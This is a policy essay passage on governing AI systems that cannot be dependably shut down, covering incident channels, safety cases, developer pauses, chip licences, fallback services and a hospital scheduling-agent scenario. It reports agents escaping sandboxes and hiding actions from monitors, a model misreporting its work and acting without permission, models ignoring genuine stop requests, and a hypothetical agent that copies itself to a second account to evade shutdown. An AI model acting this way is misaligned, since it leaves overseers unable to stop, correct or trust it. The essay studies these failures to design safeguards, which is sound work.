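Experts disagree about the threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce more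 alerts about trivial events but would also give governments a chance to act before anyone was hurt.

Triolo adds that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. For example, if Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington on 16 July whether an American system was responsible for the intrusion. American officials could not have given a reliable answer until at least 20 July, when OpenAI itself found out.

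The channel also depends on the relationship between the US and China, which other disputes can easily damage. The two countries held their first AI discussion in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests that the dispute might affect the coming talks on AI safety.

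Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the chip announcement. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed never to let AI take major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA, so it would be hard to hold either country to it.

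The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, UDN reports. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that would apply to the period when a shutdown is most likely to work, while an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong.

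## Governing systems that cannot be dependably shut down

Rules for AI systems that people may be unable to stop can apply before a model runs, while it is running, or after an attempt to stop it has failed. Rules that apply before a model runs are the most likely to work, because holding back a training run does not require a shutdown mechanism.

### Safety cases before training and release

One early rule would require developers, before they train a model, deploy it or publish its weights, to prove that they can shut it down. They could present the proof in a safety case, as other safety-critical industries already do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

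OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documents before the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continue. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

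The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes safety rules for training runs that OpenAI says it is introducing internally. The training team explains how it trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

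The automatic pause might have shortened the two-hour delay on 20 September that California alleges in its complaint, because it takes effect when nobody reads an alert within a time limit. It would not have helped with the June alarm, which the on-call staff answered but misjudged.

To show that shutdown works, a safety case should list every place where copies of the model can run, state how long a halt takes to reach them all, and report trials with agents that did not cooperate. Trials support only modest claims. If a mechanism works in *n* independent trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing at that confidence level that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Halting a thousand agents behind the same network control would not count as a thousand independent trials,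 since one fault in that control could let them all keep running. An agent that recognises a trial may also behave differently in a real emergency.

No number of trials can show that a model with published weights can be dependably shut down, because the developer cannot halt copies that other people run. A rule on publication would have to require different evidence, such as evidence that the model could not do severe harm even if someone removed its safeguards. Developers could gather some of this evidence by first offering the model as a hosted service, which they can still withdraw. But defenders need open models too. Hugging Face used one to analyse the July attack after closed models refused to help, so too strict a standard for publication would take away a useful defence.

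### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has held back its own models on safety grounds several times. It partially paused Astra in August, then released the model in early September. Later that month it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October.

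During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI repaired the faults, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether agents could find a harder one.

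Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The Straits Times reported their findings three weeks after OpenAI restarted training, so the restart depended on OpenAI's own judgment.

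OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model, in tests, was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Both faults make an agent harder to stop in time, because its operator learns of the problem late. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

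Since then, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. A review before public release alone would not have covered the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI had never released it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

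Anthropic is still delaying the initial training of its next model. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said the company would postpone it from November to January, and for longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Who judges the developer's evidence

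A developer that judges its own safety case has reasons to accept a weak one. Months before the July intrusion, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. Under its new guidelines, the training team would at least have to answer a dissent report in writing, but every person with a veto would still work for OpenAI. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, and would count an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

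Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied similar standards. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed that every company prove its safeguards are adequate before any model crosses a set level of ability. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

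Perplexity would be a poor basis for a legal trigger on its own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. For the first threshold, OpenAI would mainly test whether people can still monitor the model, which is closer to what matters for shutdown. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the thresholds.

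Amodei's proposed law goes further on enforcement. It would require developers to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, and would let the authorities block models that posed unacceptable risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, whereas Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. A waiting period lets people notice a fault before the model helps build its successor, but only if they test the model during that time.

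### Stops at several sites

Perez wants the law to require whoever controls each of the six sites where a system in use can be halted to keep a working stop there and use it when ordered. How much this helps depends on how the stops combine. Suppose three parties each have a stop that works 90% of the time, independently of the others. If any one stop is enough, the halt fails 0.1% of the time, but if a clean halt needs all three, it fails about 27% of the time.

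A clean halt often needs both the developer and the deployer, so adding more stops can give false confidence. Perez therefore proposes a shutdown plan that binds every party before the agent goes into service. The alternative is voluntary cooperation, as happened after the Conficker computer worm broke out in 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers joined to contain it, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

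Adding ways to stop a system also gives impostors more ways to halt it. Perez proposes that a separate mechanism, outside the agent, check that each order is genuine and that the sender has the authority to give it. The agent could neither decide whether the order applied to it nor disable the mechanism. This would help with a failure that Biyani and colleagues found, in which models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and then kept working.

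Operators can also limit what an agent finishes before anyone stops it. Perez suggests a legal waiting period for certain actions, so that a bank holds a transfer before settling it or a company keeps deleted files recoverable. If an agent makes one transfer a minute and the bank holds each for an hour, stopping the agent and cancelling the queue recovers the last 60 transfers. The rule needs exceptions for cases where delay is dangerous, such as an urgent order for blood.

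### Drills and emergency orders

A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of their organisations lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells products for managing such risks, which is a reason for some caution about the figure, but it is consistent with the many cases in Perez's data where nobody had the technical means to stop an agent.

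Before an organisation can hold a drill, it needs a list of its agents, the accounts they use and the work that depends on them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, on laptops and in data centres, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". In the drill, staff should switch the agent off without warning it, time how long the halt takes, and confirm from records the agent cannot edit that its activity has ended. They should also run the service without the agent for a few hours. In its September exercise, OpenAI found flaws it had not known about, which is a good argument for regular drills.

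A deployer may refuse or fail to stop an agent. For these cases, Perez would let the agency overseeing the system issue emergency orders to cloud operators, model hosting services, and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. An order would have to be necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. It would name the activity to stop, give reasons, limit the disruption to other customers, and expire after a short time unless the agency showed it was still necessary. The people affected could ask for a prompt review.

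These limits would prevent some of the problems with the June order against Anthropic, which was not based on a published standard. But the agency would have to know which machines to name, and nobody outside OpenAI knew that during the July attack. An order to an American cloud operator would not reach a copy abroad. The agency also needs its own shutdown plan. The plans that Perez found in laws and company policies all cover a firm shutting down its own system, and he cites Isaak Mengesha and colleagues (2026) on the lack of a government equivalent.

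### Licences built into chips

Some researchers propose building an off-switch into the chips. According to Perez, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed in 2024 that each advanced chip contain a security module that lets the chip work only while it holds a valid licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically, and the chip would stop if nobody did. A regulator could then halt a system without the operator's cooperation. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a sturdier version, in which thousands of separate security blocks on each chip check whether a licence is genuine.

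If licences lasted a month, a chip could keep running for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it. Daily licences would cut that to a day, but a fault that kept the licensing service offline for more than a day would stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals. An attacker who took over the service could stop them deliberately. A government could also refuse licences to a company it disliked, or threaten to cut off another country's data centres.

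Chip licences also have practical limits. Chips already in use lack the licensing module, and manufacturers in countries outside the scheme could sell chips without one. Someone with physical access to a chip may find a way around its security, which Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to prevent. A licence controls the whole chip, so refusing to renew it could stop a pharmacy's ordering system along with a dangerous agent running on the same chip. Perez points out that the scheme depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence. For example, a regulator that relied on the developer's own reports would have renewed OpenAI's licences in early July.

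Chip licences would therefore work best as a backup for the largest training runs, which use many chips in a few known places. They would do little against an agent that had already spread to ordinary computers.

### Working without the system

When an attempt to shut down an AI system fails, its developer owes warnings and containment to the people who depend on the system, but they also need a way to manage without it. Perez draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are a normal part of running complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If some shutdowns will fail whatever anyone does, the law should prepare for those failures.

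Where an agent controls physical equipment, Perez would require the equipment's maker to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or training. This would have protected the child in his overheating oven example. Such a control does nothing against harm elsewhere, such as an agent's attack on another company's computers.

Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have to keep a minimum service going when an AI system is unavailable. Each industry would have its own minimum, much less than normal service, such as enough to treat emergencies, authorise payments or keep water running. American rules already require hospitals to plan for emergencies, but Perez finds that neither these rules nor any AI law requires the capacity to deliver the service without AI.

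Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records and regularly test whether they could restore them. Perez would let individuals keep usable copies of their medical and financial records where no agent can reach them. Offline copies go out of date, though, and a copy made after an agent has started changing the records will contain the agent's errors. An institution therefore needs several copies of different ages.

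### Paying for a stop and starting again

Stopping an AI system always costs somebody money, and the fear of having to pay can delay the stop. A cloud operator has a reason to wait if the customer it cuts off can sue it but the strangers it fails to protect cannot. An industry fund could compensate those harmed by a stop and recover the money from whichever party created the danger. The fund would also cover an unnecessary stop if whoever ordered it acted reasonably on the evidence. Strict liability for the developer would not cover those losses, because the system has done no harm when a stop is unnecessary.

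Restarting needs as much care as stopping, as OpenAI's restart of 7 July showed. Perez proposes that each emergency order state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the operator has met them. Before restarting, the operator should at least have found the cause, kept the logs, and let someone independent test the repair. The system can then return with few permissions and regain the rest gradually.

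### A hospital network's scheduling agent

Suppose a group of six hospitals uses an AI agent to book operations, assign nurses to shifts and message patients, and has told it to keep the operating theatres full. One night the agent begins cancelling long operations because short ones fill the gaps in the schedule better. At six the next morning, a nurse notices that a patient who needs heart surgery is no longer on the schedule.

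The nurse cannot tell whether the agent is misaligned or someone has made an ordinary change, but she can press a button that suspends its bookings and calls an engineer. The network holds every cancellation for 30 minutes before it takes effect, so the engineer can discard the most recent ones. Staff phone the patients whose cancellations have already taken effect. The network revokes the agent's credentials, the cloud operator suspends the machines that run its program, and the developer blocks its access to the model.

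The engineer then checks the booking database from a separate computer and finds that appointments are still changing. The agent had created a second account the week before, and a copy of its program is running there. The shutdown has failed, so the network disconnects the database and the hospitals switch to printed schedules.

If the network prints schedules every 12 hours and staff normally make 20 changes an hour, they may have to reconstruct up to 240 changes by hand. Printing every four hours would reduce the maximum to 80. The latest printout may already include the agent's cancellations, so staff compare it with the one from the previous afternoon. For the next two days, the hospitals handle emergencies, births, dialysis and cancer treatment, and postpone most other appointments.

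| Party | What it must have ready | What it does when the first stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital network (deployer) | A list of the agent's accounts, a suspend button, delayed cancellations, printed schedules and staff who have practised using them | Disconnects the database, runs the minimum service and telephones patients |
| Developer | A way to block one customer's agents, logs the agents cannot edit, and engineers on call | Searches for the same fault at other customers and warns them |
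| Cloud operator | A way to suspend the agent's machines without affecting the network's other services | Looks for copies elsewhere on its machines and preserves their logs |
| Health regulator | A minimum standard of service, a contact for each party and the power to issue emergency orders | Orders any party that refuses to act, and sends urgent patients to other hospitals |
| Independent evaluator | Access to the logs and a test version of the system | Tests the repair before the agent returns |

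When the network brings the agent back, the agent should at first work in one hospital and only propose bookings for staff to approve. The network should also change the instruction that tells the agent to keep the theatres full, since an agent that follows it too literally may cancel the same operations again. The preparations are a burden for hospitals that are short of staff, and a small clinic could not manage all of them. It could instead use a system that never books anything without a person's approval, and keep a printed copy of the week's appointments.

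### Whether to build such systems at all

The hospital can recover from its agent's failure because most of the patients can have their operations later and the fund can pay for the disruption. thezvi similarly accepts some expected damage from AI training if the developer could pay for all of it and does, but treats damage that might be unlimited differently. The argument for prohibition is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm and that nobody can reliably stop.

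Shutdown resistance strengthens this argument because it undermines the other safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, points out that a promise to halt training or delete a model's weights may be worthless if the model can evade shutdown. The model might also hide its abilities in tests, so the developer would not know when to keep its promise. Altman and Brockman add that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. According to OpenAI, they propose limiting how far such systems may exceed human abilities and relaxing the limits as safety techniques improve. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outside parties had approved its safeguards. thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit.

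In his November essay, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology has great benefits, WPXI reports. Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He heads a company that sells AI, so he has an obvious interest in whether development stops, though this does not make his argument wrong.

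The earlier calculation of when to stop a system shows that the disagreement over a ban depends on whether the system can be stopped later. Let *H*, the loss if nobody ever stops a misaligned system, be 1,000 again, but raise *C*, the value of the system's service, to 100 to represent large benefits. If nobody can ever stop the system, not building it has the lower expected loss when the chance of misalignment is above about 9%. If a later stop would work 99% of the time, and the damage done before the stop is 1, the threshold rises to about 90%. A dependable shutdown mechanism is therefore the best argument against a ban, and a developer that cannot demonstrate one has a much weaker case for going ahead.

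Amodei's point about other countries also affects the threshold. Suppose that if one developer holds back, a rival is 90% likely to build an equally dangerous system anyway. Holding back then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, and the threshold for an unstoppable system rises from 9% to 50%. A ban that bound every developer would return it to 9%. The calculation supports a shared ban much more strongly than restraint by a single company. But the likelihood that a rival would build the system does not excuse a company that goes ahead, just as the waiting colleague did not excuse Howard-Snyder's SS officer.

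A shared ban would require governments to know who is training which AI systems and to be able to stop anyone who breaks the rules. They would need oversight of large data centres and perhaps chip licences. Both are also the main tools for managing the risk without a ban, so governments could start building them before they agree on where a ban should begin.

In the meantime, the most defensible prohibition would bar developers from training or deploying a system capable of irreversible harm until an independent body had accepted their evidence that people could stop it. Supporters of managing the risk can accept this rule if they believe such evidence is possible, and supporters of a ban can accept it if the body is willing to refuse approval. The rule would not affect most current uses of AI, including the hospital's scheduling agent. Fallbacks would still be needed because the independent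 body could be wrong and someone could break the rule in secret.
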